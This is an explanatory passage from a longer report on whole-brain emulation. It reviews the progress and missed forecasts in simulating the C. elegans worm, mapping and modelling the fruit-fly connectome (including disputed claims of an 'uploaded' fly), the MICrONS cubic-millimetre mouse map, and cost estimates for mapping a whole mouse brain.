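The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma and colleagues in Beijing published in December 2024. It runs as a closed loop. Food in the virtual environment stimulates the sensory neurons, the network activates 96 muscles, and the muscles bend a soft body in a three-dimensional fluid. As the body moves, the concentration of food around it changes, which changes the input to the neurons. OpenWorm's simulation sends signals from the neurons to the body but none back.

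The model moves through its environment in a realistic zigzag, and its movement changes when the researchers alter its synapses. Its neurons have several compartments, with synapses and gap junctions placed along their branches. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the network covers all 302 neurons. But OpenWorm's roadmap lists fitting all 302 neurons as an extension of BAAIWorm's method, so the team may not have fitted all of them equally well.

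Software adjusted the strengths and delays of BAAIWorm's connections until the model matched electrical measurements from real worms. The Hiroshima team had fitted its model's connections to the movement it wanted. Matching the neurons' electrical behaviour is an improvement, because movement alone is weak evidence, and researchers have trained a virtual fly to walk using a worm's connectome. BAAIWorm's senses are simplified, and its designers arranged the muscles in four equal groups for convenience. Its connection strengths stay fixed after fitting and do not come from any individual worm, so it could not pass Kaufman's test.

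If BAAIWorm does include all the neurons, it is a plausible candidate for a minimal brain emulation, which needs neither plasticity nor neuromodulators. By that lenient standard, someone could argue that Kaufman's forecast came true three years late, but BAAIWorm does not meet Kaufman's own standard.

Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict about the next 20 seconds of activity, but their predictions become unreliable over longer periods. The model also has no body and no sensory input.

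Better recordings would help both approaches. In one of the largest datasets, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons, half the nervous system, in each of some 60 freely moving worms, taking 1.7 measurements a second for 16 minutes. An essay in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) says that tools for mapping, stimulating and recording already work at the scale of the worm's entire nervous system, but recordings in 2025 still fell well short of that scale.

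OpenWorm has begun to publish dates. Its 2026 roadmap describes the current simulation as 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles, usually run for 15 milliseconds, much less than the time of one wriggle. The targets include 128 distinct classes of neuron by September 2026, a worm that responds to touch by December 2026, and working models of three organ systems by June 2027. None of these stages is marked as complete. The roadmap also says that the project has committed to no calendar dates for its phases, while OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises a model of all 959 non-reproductive cells "over 18 months". The milestones have detailed success criteria, which make them far easier to score than Idili's resolution. For example, the worm should start to reverse within a second of a tap on its front end and travel backwards at least one body length.

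The Allen Institute made a vaguer forecast in May 2026, when it suggested that researchers might reproduce the workings of a small animal's brain within several years. That forecast would be hard to prove wrong, regardless of progress on simulating the worm.

### Was the problem a lack of money?

Dalrymple received about $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and about $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. He put the full cost of Nemaload at about $1 million, and later wrote that he would not have had to cancel the project if he had started with that much. OpenWorm relied on volunteers and raised $121,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in 2014. The EU gave the Human Brain Project more than 3,000 times as much. In *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, Larson (2026) announced in May that White, who had mapped the connectome, had made the largest single gift in OpenWorm's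 history. The money will pay for updates to an online worm viewer and for student travel.

The shortage of people was just as severe. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, across all species. Dalrymple thinks part of the reason is that academic careers reward projects that advance a single specialty and are likely to explain something new about nature. Uploading a worm requires advances in several specialties at once and might produce a technical capability that explains nothing by itself.

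So nobody has really tested what a large, well-funded effort could do, and the missed dates are weak evidence that the worm is impossibly hard to simulate. The forecasts were still bad. Dalrymple didn't make either of his percentages conditional on funding, so they should have included the chance that he would run out of money and nobody would replace him. Kaufman has a slightly better excuse, because he assumed that the people working on the problem in 2011 would carry on.

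It is also doubtful that $1 million would have been enough, since the figure comes from the same person who expected to finish in two or three years. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), by a researcher who is trying to simulate the worm, attributes the failure to the tools available in 2013, when the necessary methods for observing living neurons either did not exist or weren't ready for practical use. Much better calcium sensors and faster microscopes appeared between 2013 and 2015, and a method of colouring the worm's neurons so that researchers could tell them apart followed in 2021. Nemaload would have had to invent some of these tools itself or wait for others to do so.

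Later events help separate the two explanations. In 2023, Randi and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one Dalrymple had proposed, about ten years after he expected to finish. More money in 2012 might well have brought it forward. But three years after the experiment, nobody has used the measurements to build a simulated worm that passes Kaufman's test. The Asterisk essay argues that this will require recordings from thousands of animals, which would mostly take money and time. Kaufman's test also requires a way to read the strengths of an individual worm's connections, and a rule for how they change when it learns. Nobody had either in 2011, even on a small scale, so a forecaster could have recognised then that the milestone was understanding-bound.

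## The fruit fly: a finished map and the claim of an uploaded brain

The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system. In January 2020, researchers in Virginia expected to finish a map of the fly's entire nervous system by 2022. They announced the finished map in October 2025, about three years late. Five months later, a start-up in San Francisco said it had "uploaded" a fly. This claim is much weaker, because the virtual fly's brain did not control its legs.

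### A late but successful map

The Janelia Research Campus, part of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, began its fly-mapping project in about 2009. According to *Unveiling the Biggest and Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain Yet* (2020), published by Janelia, the campus's director Gerry Rubin estimated at the start that tracing every neuron by hand would take 250 people two decades. He thought the job needed better engineering and organisation rather than a scientific breakthrough, but the team would have to become more than 100 times as efficient.

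Five years later, that still looked far off. Janelia's *FlyEM Project Proposal* (2014) set the goal of mapping the fly's whole central nervous system but gave no date. The team had just reconstructed seven of the roughly 800 columns in one visual region. Marking the synapses in those seven columns had taken 2.2 person-years, so at the same rate all 800 would have taken about 250 person-years. The proposal concluded that the project needed much better automation.

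Much of that automation came from Google. Earlier programs had found the boundaries between cells, coloured in the pieces and then tried to join them. Google's program, a flood-filling network, follows one neuron at a time through the images and uses its earlier predictions to decide where the cell continues. Rubin estimated that working with Google made the project more than ten times faster. The program still sometimes merged two neurons or split one, and by 2020 Janelia employed nearly 50 people to trace neurons and correct such errors.

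In January 2020 the team released the "hemibrain", a map of 25,000 neurons in about a third of a female fly's brain. Janelia said in the same announcement that it was on track to map an entire fly nervous system by 2022. Its microscopes were already photographing a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

Another group finished a whole brain first. Davi Bock, then at Janelia, had started photographing a female fly's brain in 2013 with a faster type of microscope. The Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome* (2021) reports that Bock's team made the images freely available in 2018, when people still had to do most of the tracing by hand. The FlyWire consortium, whose leaders include Sebastian Seung, used automated tracing and human proofreading to turn the images into a complete map, published in October 2024. FlyWire does not seem to have publicly promised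 a completion date.

| Map | Neurons | Released | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's estimate for tracing by hand | 100,000 | Never attempted | 5,000 person-years |
| Hemibrain | 25,000 | January 2020 | Not given |
| FlyWire, female brain | 139,255 | October 2024 | 33 person-years for the first version |
| Janelia, male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | October 2025 | 44 person-years |

FlyWire's map leaves out the nerve cord, so it did not fulfil Janelia's forecast, but the male map did. Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced the male map on 6 October 2025, and Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. If "by 2022" meant the end of that year, Janelia had allowed itself three years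 and took almost six to announce the map.

Automation saved even more work than Rubin had hoped. The figure of 44 person-years comes from *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, a page by MRC LMB, one of Janelia's partners in Cambridge. At 2,000 working hours a year, the male map took about half an hour per neuron, whereas tracing by hand would have taken about 100 hours. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, because the 44 person-years cover only the reconstruction and not the years engineers spent on microscopes and software.

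The map is also less final than the word "complete" suggests. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a blog post for investors, reports that only 40.1 per cent of the map's connections have proofread neurons at both ends.

When Janelia made its forecast in 2020, the map was a scaling-bound milestone, because the team had just mapped a third of a brain and needed to map more by the same method. A date given in 2009 would have been much riskier, since nobody had yet shown that software could trace neurons well enough.

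### A brain model with one adjustable number

The 2024 map soon had a working model to go with it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire's data. They used point neurons and gave every cell the same properties. A cell's voltage adjusts to its input over about 20 milliseconds, while the input itself fades over about 5. When neuron $j$ fires, the input to neuron $i$ changes by

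$$w_{ji} = 0.275 \text{ mV} \times s_j \times n_{ji}$$

The connectome supplies $n_{ji}$, the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. The sign $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The team set the sign from each neuron's transmitter, which software had predicted from the microscope images. A neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. With these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

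The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they set to 0.275 millivolts. They took the other constants from earlier studies of flies. This makes the model's successes more informative, because adjusting one number leaves little room to fit a desired result.

The model is severely simplified. It leaves out neuron shapes, gap junctions, neuropeptides, internal states such as hunger, and cells that signal without spikes. Its neurons are also silent until they receive input, whereas many real neurons fire all the time.

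Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire every time. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random and ran the simulation 100 more times, MN9 fired in only one run, so the result depended on the fly's real wiring.

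The researchers also compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 of them produced it. The model's predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis, and someone who predicted "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent, so the 10 correct predictions of movement are more impressive than the total score.

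Some predictions were surprising. The model predicted that one group of taste neurons, known as Ir94e, would suppress feeding, although earlier work suggested that these neurons attracted flies to mildly salty food. It also predicted that the suppression would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Experiments in living flies confirmed both predictions. In a separate circuit, which makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to the same cell. The model predicted that only one group would strongly activate it, and recordings confirmed this.

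The model's failures mostly follow from its simplifications. In real flies, activating a cell type named Phantom makes the proboscis extend. Phantom seems to do this by inhibiting a second neuron that otherwise inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. The model also failed to predict the role of a cell type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing the cells. A wiring diagram does not record neuropeptide signals, as was already clear from the worm.

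Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Without the 106 light-activation tests, where "no movement" was usually the right answer, the figure was 84 per cent. These are good results for such a simple model, but they cover two circuits that biologists already understood unusually well. The researchers chose feeding partly because the taste neurons and the motor neurons that move the proboscis are in the mapped brain. Walking also depends on the nerve cord, which the map did not include.

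When the research came out, Seung told The New York Times (2024) that mind uploading, for a fly at least, was "becoming mainstream science".

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate the human brain, employs Philip Shiu, the model's lead author. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae and then ate. On 8 March the company's chief executive called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He added that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the company could not trace the fly's motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body.

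Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a fly. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, activate matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
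2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few chosen neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers move the body's joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers in the last step produced most of the behavior that viewers noticed. Eon's engineers had slightly modified existing controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon simulated none of them. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a fly's brain to its body, but Eon used only a handful and manually set how strongly each one affected the body. A separate model of the fly's visual system was running, but Eon called its activity "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did.

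Eon's article was much more careful than Andregg's post. It described the fly as an integration of published components and warned against treating it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour. But far more people saw the video. Wissner-Gross had written that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain", as quoted by Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*

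The 91 per cent figure matches the share of predictions that Shiu and colleagues confirmed in 2024, when the model had no body, so it does not appear to measure the virtual fly's behaviour either. Eon's article did not explain the figure, and a reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not work out what it meant. Wissner-Gross's announcement, excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, said that the 2024 model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the result of the light-activation tests and, like the 91 per cent, does not show how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

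Independent neuroscientists criticised the upload claim. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*) that Eon should have compared the behaviour with data from real flies. He understood that hype could help a company raise money, but he did not find the claim credible. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain. Andregg stood by the claim and argued that uploading comes in degrees.

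The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives the clearest objection. If a short script replaced the connectome and made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward, the video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's makers had already published a video of similar behaviour without using a connectome. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, adds in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even badly timed signals into a normal-looking step.

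The brain model still has some value. It probably used something like the fly's own pathways to select feeding or grooming, since Shiu and colleagues had tested both circuits. But that evidence comes from the 2024 experiments, and the video adds little to it. Shiu later conceded that the virtual fly was not a "full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

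Eon is also aiming for a mouse brain within two years. The Verge reported this as a goal, and Wright reported it as a prediction. If it was a prediction, its deadline is 2028.

### Flies that play video games

The publication of the male connectome in September 2026 prompted many amateur demonstrations, in which programmers connected it to the games Beat Saber, Doom and Minecraft, and to a robot. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) enjoyed the videos but wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly.

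He looked for the programs behind them. Most of those he found did not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber player's creator said it had been overtrained on one song and could not play others. It made little use of its visual input and had mostly memorised a sequence of moves. Other programmers had trained a flexible artificial network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the strengths of the connectome's own connections until the program played well. Mineault wrote that with enough training of this kind, "the connectome is beside the point".

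Mineault thinks the male map could still allow better simulations. Because it includes the nerve cord, researchers can in principle follow signals from the brain to the nerves that drive the muscles, without relying on a separate controller that can already walk. They would still have to find or guess the values that a connectome doesn't supply. He considers a working loop through an unaltered connectome an unsolved research problem.

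He also explains why success with flies may not carry over to mammals. Fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next, and their wiring determines much of what they do. In the mammalian cortex, more depends on learning. A model that uses only synapse counts could therefore work quite well for a fly's reflexes and much less well for a mouse.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington had been working on a similar problem since December 2025. After Eon's video came out, she and her colleagues hurried to publish an experiment in which they gave a virtual fly the brain of a worm. They called the experiment a "digital sphinx", after the mythical creature with a human head and a lion's body.

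*The digital sphinx* used a network built from the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, with its settings kept fixed. The fly's body sent sensory signals to the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network turned the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers trained this artificial network by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that score higher. The score depended on how well the body copied the walking of a real fly.

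The fly walked, but a worm has no legs, so the worm's wiring could not have contained instructions for walking. The training produced the walk, and the worm's neurons supplied at most a varied or rhythmic signal for the artificial network to use. Brunton's team suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

This affects how much anyone can learn from watching a model walk. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

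$$\frac{P(\text{walks} \mid \text{accurate fly brain})}{P(\text{walks} \mid \text{some other network})}$$

If the body would walk with any network attached, the ratio is close to 1 and the walking is not evidence about the brain. In the shuffling test by Shiu and colleagues, the real wiring activated MN9 in every run and the shuffled wiring did so in one run out of 100, a ratio of about 100. That strongly favours the real wiring over a shuffled version, but it can't show that the rest of the model is right. Eon did not report a similar test of its virtual fly.

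The sphinx has weaknesses too. Its reviewers at the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but noted that the team had not tried a random network. They also doubted that the model was as meaningless as the team claimed. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and flies walk with the help of rhythm-generating circuits, so the artificial network may have been using a real rhythm from the worm. If so, the approach might fail for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as finding a route by sight.

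It isn't an exact copy of Eon's method either. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's account describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. The objection applies in both cases, because the ability to walk came from outside the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were attached to NeuroMechFly the way Eon attached its model.

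One reviewer noted that the same criticism applies to academic work. For example, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with the same structure as the fly's connectome, trained with reinforcement learning to move a simulated body.

Another reviewer asked how the team would have known that its model was wrong if it had used a fly's brain instead of a worm's. Researchers could start by replacing the connectome with a random network. They could also check activity that the model was not trained to produce. A real fly, for example, has a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Carboncopies wants any claimed emulation to reproduce such patterns and to carry the scanned fly's individual memories. Eon has shown neither. Its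 fly also could not pass the learning step of the test Kaufman proposed for worms in 2014, because the model's synapses never change.

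## The mouse: a cubic millimetre delivered and a whole brain still to map

A mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and nobody has mapped all of it at the level of synapses. In 2016 the US government began Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a five-year, $100 million programme to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about a five-hundredth of the whole. The researchers also had to record the activity of the same neurons and use what they learned to build better machine-learning algorithms.

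### Three goals and a five-year schedule

The money came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted software that could recognise a pattern from one or two examples, as people can. Its call for proposals, *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) Program* (2015), promised a "quantum leap" in machine learning and divided the work into three phases, each ending with a test of the teams' algorithms. The algorithms would have to judge similarity in the first phase, generalise and classify in the second, and recognise things despite changes in appearance in the third. By the end they were supposed to perform complex tasks with "human-like proficiency".

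IARPA hired three teams, which planned to record the activity and connections of 100,000 neurons while a rodent carried out visual and learning tasks, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Two teams would slice the tissue and photograph it with electron microscopes. The third hoped to label every neuron with its own DNA sequence and identify which labels met at synapses, which nobody had yet managed to do. Sebastian Seung, whose Princeton laboratory belonged to one of the microscope teams, told GeekWire that the goal was to "fully reconstruct" a volume more than 1,000 times larger than before.

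Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, said a map might improve software by narrowing the millions of small choices involved in turning a theory of how the brain computes into a working program. Programmers had been guessing at those choices, and measurements from the cortex would rule some options out. The teams agreed that applying the measurements to software would be the hardest part. David Mumford, a mathematician outside the programme, thought the teams might well get the recordings, but he called the transfer to artificial networks "a little more far out".

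His doubt was reasonable given what people knew in 2016. One of the teams had already imaged a piece of mouse brain, producing a dataset one-twentieth the size of the planned one, so making the map was mostly a matter of scaling up. But no one had shown, at any scale, how to turn a map of synapses into a better algorithm.

### How the team mapped a cubic millimetre

A team at Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute and Princeton produced the finished map using a single mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

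The Baylor group first recorded the mouse's excitatory neurons with calcium imaging. In 14 sessions over about a week, the mouse watched videos, including clips from films and sports, with its head held still and its feet on a treadmill. The team then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where technicians cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if they risked losing several slices in a row, which would make neurons hard to follow across the gap. Five automated electron microscopes then photographed the slices for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of images.

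Software at Princeton aligned the images, traced the cells and marked 524 million synapses. Bae and colleagues compared a sample of its results with synapses people had identified by eye. About 96 per cent of the software's detections were real, and it had found about 89 per cent of the real synapses. If those rates hold throughout the volume, about 21 million of the detections are false and the software missed about 62 million synapses.

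Proofreading, the last step, is still going on. Axons, which are long and thin, take the most work. Proofread axons have needed between 100 and 1,000 corrections each. A full-time proofreader extending axons makes 400 to 600 corrections a week, so one axon can take from a day to two and a half weeks.

### What the programme delivered

| Goal | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Complete wiring of a cubic millimetre | 524 million synapses in 0.93 cubic millimetres, with proofread axons for 1,433 of 84,035 neurons |
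| Recordings | 100,000 neurons, during visual and learning tasks | About 76,000 excitatory neurons, while the mouse watched videos |
| Algorithms | Human-like performance on complex tasks | Better resistance to noise in tests on visual scenes |

The consortium put its data online in 2021, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, so a first version of the map arrived on schedule. Ten papers followed in April 2025. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that they took more than seven years of work by over 150 scientists.

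IARPA had improved its chances by funding three attempts. An archived programme page, IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, still listed Harvard, which led another team, among the main contractors. The agency's closing summary, *MICrONS*, lists only Baylor, the Allen Institute and Princeton.

The map is much more complete for dendrites, which receive signals, than for axons, which send them. Princeton University (2025) said that people had proofread "a major portion" of the diagram, but only 1.7 per cent of the neurons had proofread axons. Where the software had assigned an incoming synapse to a cell, it was right 99 per cent of the time, so researchers can often identify the receiving cell without proofreading it. Even proofreading an axon doesn't reveal all its targets. One fully proofread neuron has 1,412 outgoing synapses, and 359 of them end on fragments that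 nobody has connected to a cell. The programme delivered a very large map that researchers can already use, but it did not "fully reconstruct" the tissue.

The team recorded about three quarters of the planned number of neurons. It recorded them in separate sessions, never all at once, and did not record inhibitory neurons. It also had to find each recorded cell again in the microscope images. Two automatic methods agreed on a match for 29,620 neurons, and those matches agreed with experts' choices 89 per cent of the time. In the published sessions, the mouse watched videos and did no learning task.

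These shortfalls look small beside Francis Crick's expectations. In 1979 Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, and the firing of all its neurons, as an example of "the impossible". Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the team had achieved it. The team still hasn't done everything Crick described, but few neuroscientists would now call the rest impossible.

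### The missing leap in machine learning

The third goal went much less well, with some real progress but nothing close to a leap to human-like learning. IARPA reports that in mid-2019 the programme showed for the first time that an algorithm informed by neuroscience could outperform the state of the art. By the end, the teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that coped better with noise in difficult visual scenes. IARPA's summary doesn't name the tests or give the size of the improvement.

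The schedule made the goal harder. Each round of algorithms was supposed to draw on experiments from the previous phase, and the first round had only the existing literature to use. But the five-year programme did not finish the cubic-millimetre map until its fifth year, which left no time to learn from it. The map became public in 2021, two years after the proof of concept, so the 2019 algorithm can have used at most an early part of it.

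In 2025 John Ngai of the BRAIN Initiative wrote that the answer to whether AI could improve by learning from the brain was now "closer to 'yes'", but he still described the benefit to AI as mainly in the future. Machine learning had advanced enormously since 2016, including at learning from a few examples, though most of the progress came from larger artificial networks trained on more data. A forecaster who predicted in 2016 that algorithms would improve would have been right, but wrong to expect the improvement to come from the wiring of a mouse's cortex.

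### A model that predicts activity without explaining it

Researchers also used the recordings to build a model of the visual cortex without using the map. They trained a recurrent neural network, an artificial network that carries information from one moment to the next, to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to a video. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes how they could then give the network new videos and calculate each neuron's likely response. Princeton University calls models of this kind digital twins.

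Scoring such predictions takes some care, because a neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same thing. Bae and colleagues therefore repeated six clips ten times in every session. Suppose the video accounts for a variance $\sigma_s^2$ in a neuron's activity and everything else accounts for $\sigma_n^2$. The correlation between a single response and the prediction of a model that sees only the video cannot, on average, exceed

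$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

If the video explains half the variance, even a perfect model of this kind would reach only about 0.71.

Even a high score would not explain why the neurons respond as they do. The network is a brain simulation but not an emulation, because its internal units do not represent particular cells or synapses. Researchers therefore can't cut a connection in the model to find out what the same cut would do in the mouse.

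The model did help researchers find an explanation, though. They used it to work out what each neuron responds to, which let them compare thousands of neurons on equal terms, and then compared the results with the wiring in the map. Excitatory neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, and this held across layers of the cortex and between visual areas.

### What a whole mouse brain would cost

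The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. This 165-fold drop took 39 years, so the cost halved roughly every five years. Zanichelli and colleagues credit faster microscopes and automated tracing for the drop.

Mouse neurons are larger and more branched. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, and that one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that price, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion. For a billion-dollar map, the cost would have to fall to about $14 per neuron, which would take until the late 2050s if costs kept halving every five years or so.

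*Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British research charity Wellcome, gave a lower estimate of about 100,000 person-years for manual proofreading with the technology of the day. According to Schons, the proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for imaging, and the whole job would take up to 17 years. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops cheaper mapping methods, adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells automatically.

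Wellcome assumed that some of the work would go faster than it had for MICrONS. Its figure allows only about three hours of proofreading per neuron, rather than 40. Part of that reduction is justified, since many of a mouse's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum. The imaging budget assumed 20 microscopes running for five years, but at the pace of the MICrONS microscopes they would have needed more than 60 years.

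The total was still dominated by one term. If better software reduces proofreading by a factor $k$, the cost becomes

$$C(k) = C_{\text{imaging}} + C_{\text{tracing}} + \frac{C_{\text{proofreading}}}{k}$$

In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and scores how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. It learned what neurons look like from thousands that people had already checked. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The table applies that factor to the 2023 estimate, then includes the savings Payne expects in the other stages.

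| Stage | 2023 estimate | With 80 times less proofreading | With cheaper imaging and tracing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and automatic tracing | $800 million | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $90–260 million | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.1–1.4 billion | $120–370 million |

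An 80-fold saving in proofreading cuts the total cost only 7- to 16-fold, because the other stages then account for most of it. The last column depends on expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. Payne expects this to cut imaging costs tenfold, and more efficient software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. E11 Bio also gives neurons different combinations of proteins, which show up as colours and help software tell neighbouring cells apart. Schons mentions a path to mapping a whole mouse brain for $100 million, but later in the same essay he estimates the cost of a first map in the "low hundreds of millions", which fits these figures better.

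The size of the saving is uncertain. Google tested PATHFINDER on axons in a small sample of mouse cortex. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years. That is 27 times less than Wellcome's figure, rather than 80 times, and proofreading would cost roughly $260 million to $780 million. *Autoproof* (2025) reports a smaller saving with a different program on the male fly's nervous system, where 90 per cent of the needed joins took 20 per cent of the effort. But even a fivefold saving would cut billions of dollars from the cost of mapping a mouse brain.

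Anyone who read the 2023 figures as a prediction was therefore probably too pessimistic by a large factor, as new software showed within two years. Schons, who read them that way, remembers finding brain emulation "absurd" when he saw them. Wellcome avoided this mistake by presenting the cost as what the work would take with existing tools, and it urged researchers to reduce proofreading first. When a single step accounts for about nine tenths of a budget, one invention can change the whole forecast, and many people have a reason to look for it. The halving rate since 1986 would also have made a forecaster too pessimistic. However, the new totals are forecasts too, since nobody has yet mapped a large piece of mouse brain at these prices.

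### Targets for larger volumes and the whole brain

The next step is to map a volume about ten times the size of the MICrONS one. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the BRAIN CONNECTS programme, with $150 million for 11 projects. One of them, led by Harvard, is mapping 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Google Research, which is contributing computing and analysis, says this is 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain. The grant record, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, gives an end date of 31 August 2028. The Allen Institute has NIH money to map another 10 cubic millimetres. In Britain, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award for a project that includes mouse regions below the cortex, but sets no date for them.

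The dates for a whole mouse brain are further apart.

| Source | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, December 2024 | Prediction that it "could happen" in five years | End of 2029 |
| Schons, 2026 | A path to a map in about five years, given the money | About 2031 |
| NIH programme, as Schons describes it | Infrastructure for a complete map | 2033 |
| Wellcome, 2023 | Goal of 10 to 15 years | 2033 to 2038 |
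| MICrONS researchers, as Zimmer reports | Hope of finishing in a decade, with new methods | About 2035 |

Payne made the boldest forecast, in a post that also asked for partners and announced his organisation's own method. But the forecast includes a rate that outsiders can check before 2029. E11 Bio aims to increase the volume it maps about tenfold each year, or 100,000-fold in five years. MICrONS was considered ambitious for attempting a 1,000-fold increase in the same time.

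Funding cuts could delay all of these plans. Zimmer reports that Congress cut the BRAIN Initiative's funding by 40 per cent in 2024, and that President Trump signed a further cut of 20 per cent in March 2025. If the second cut applied to the already reduced budget, the programme had lost just over half its funding less than two years after NIH began paying for the larger maps.

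## Formal forecasts of whole brain emulation, 2008 to 2026

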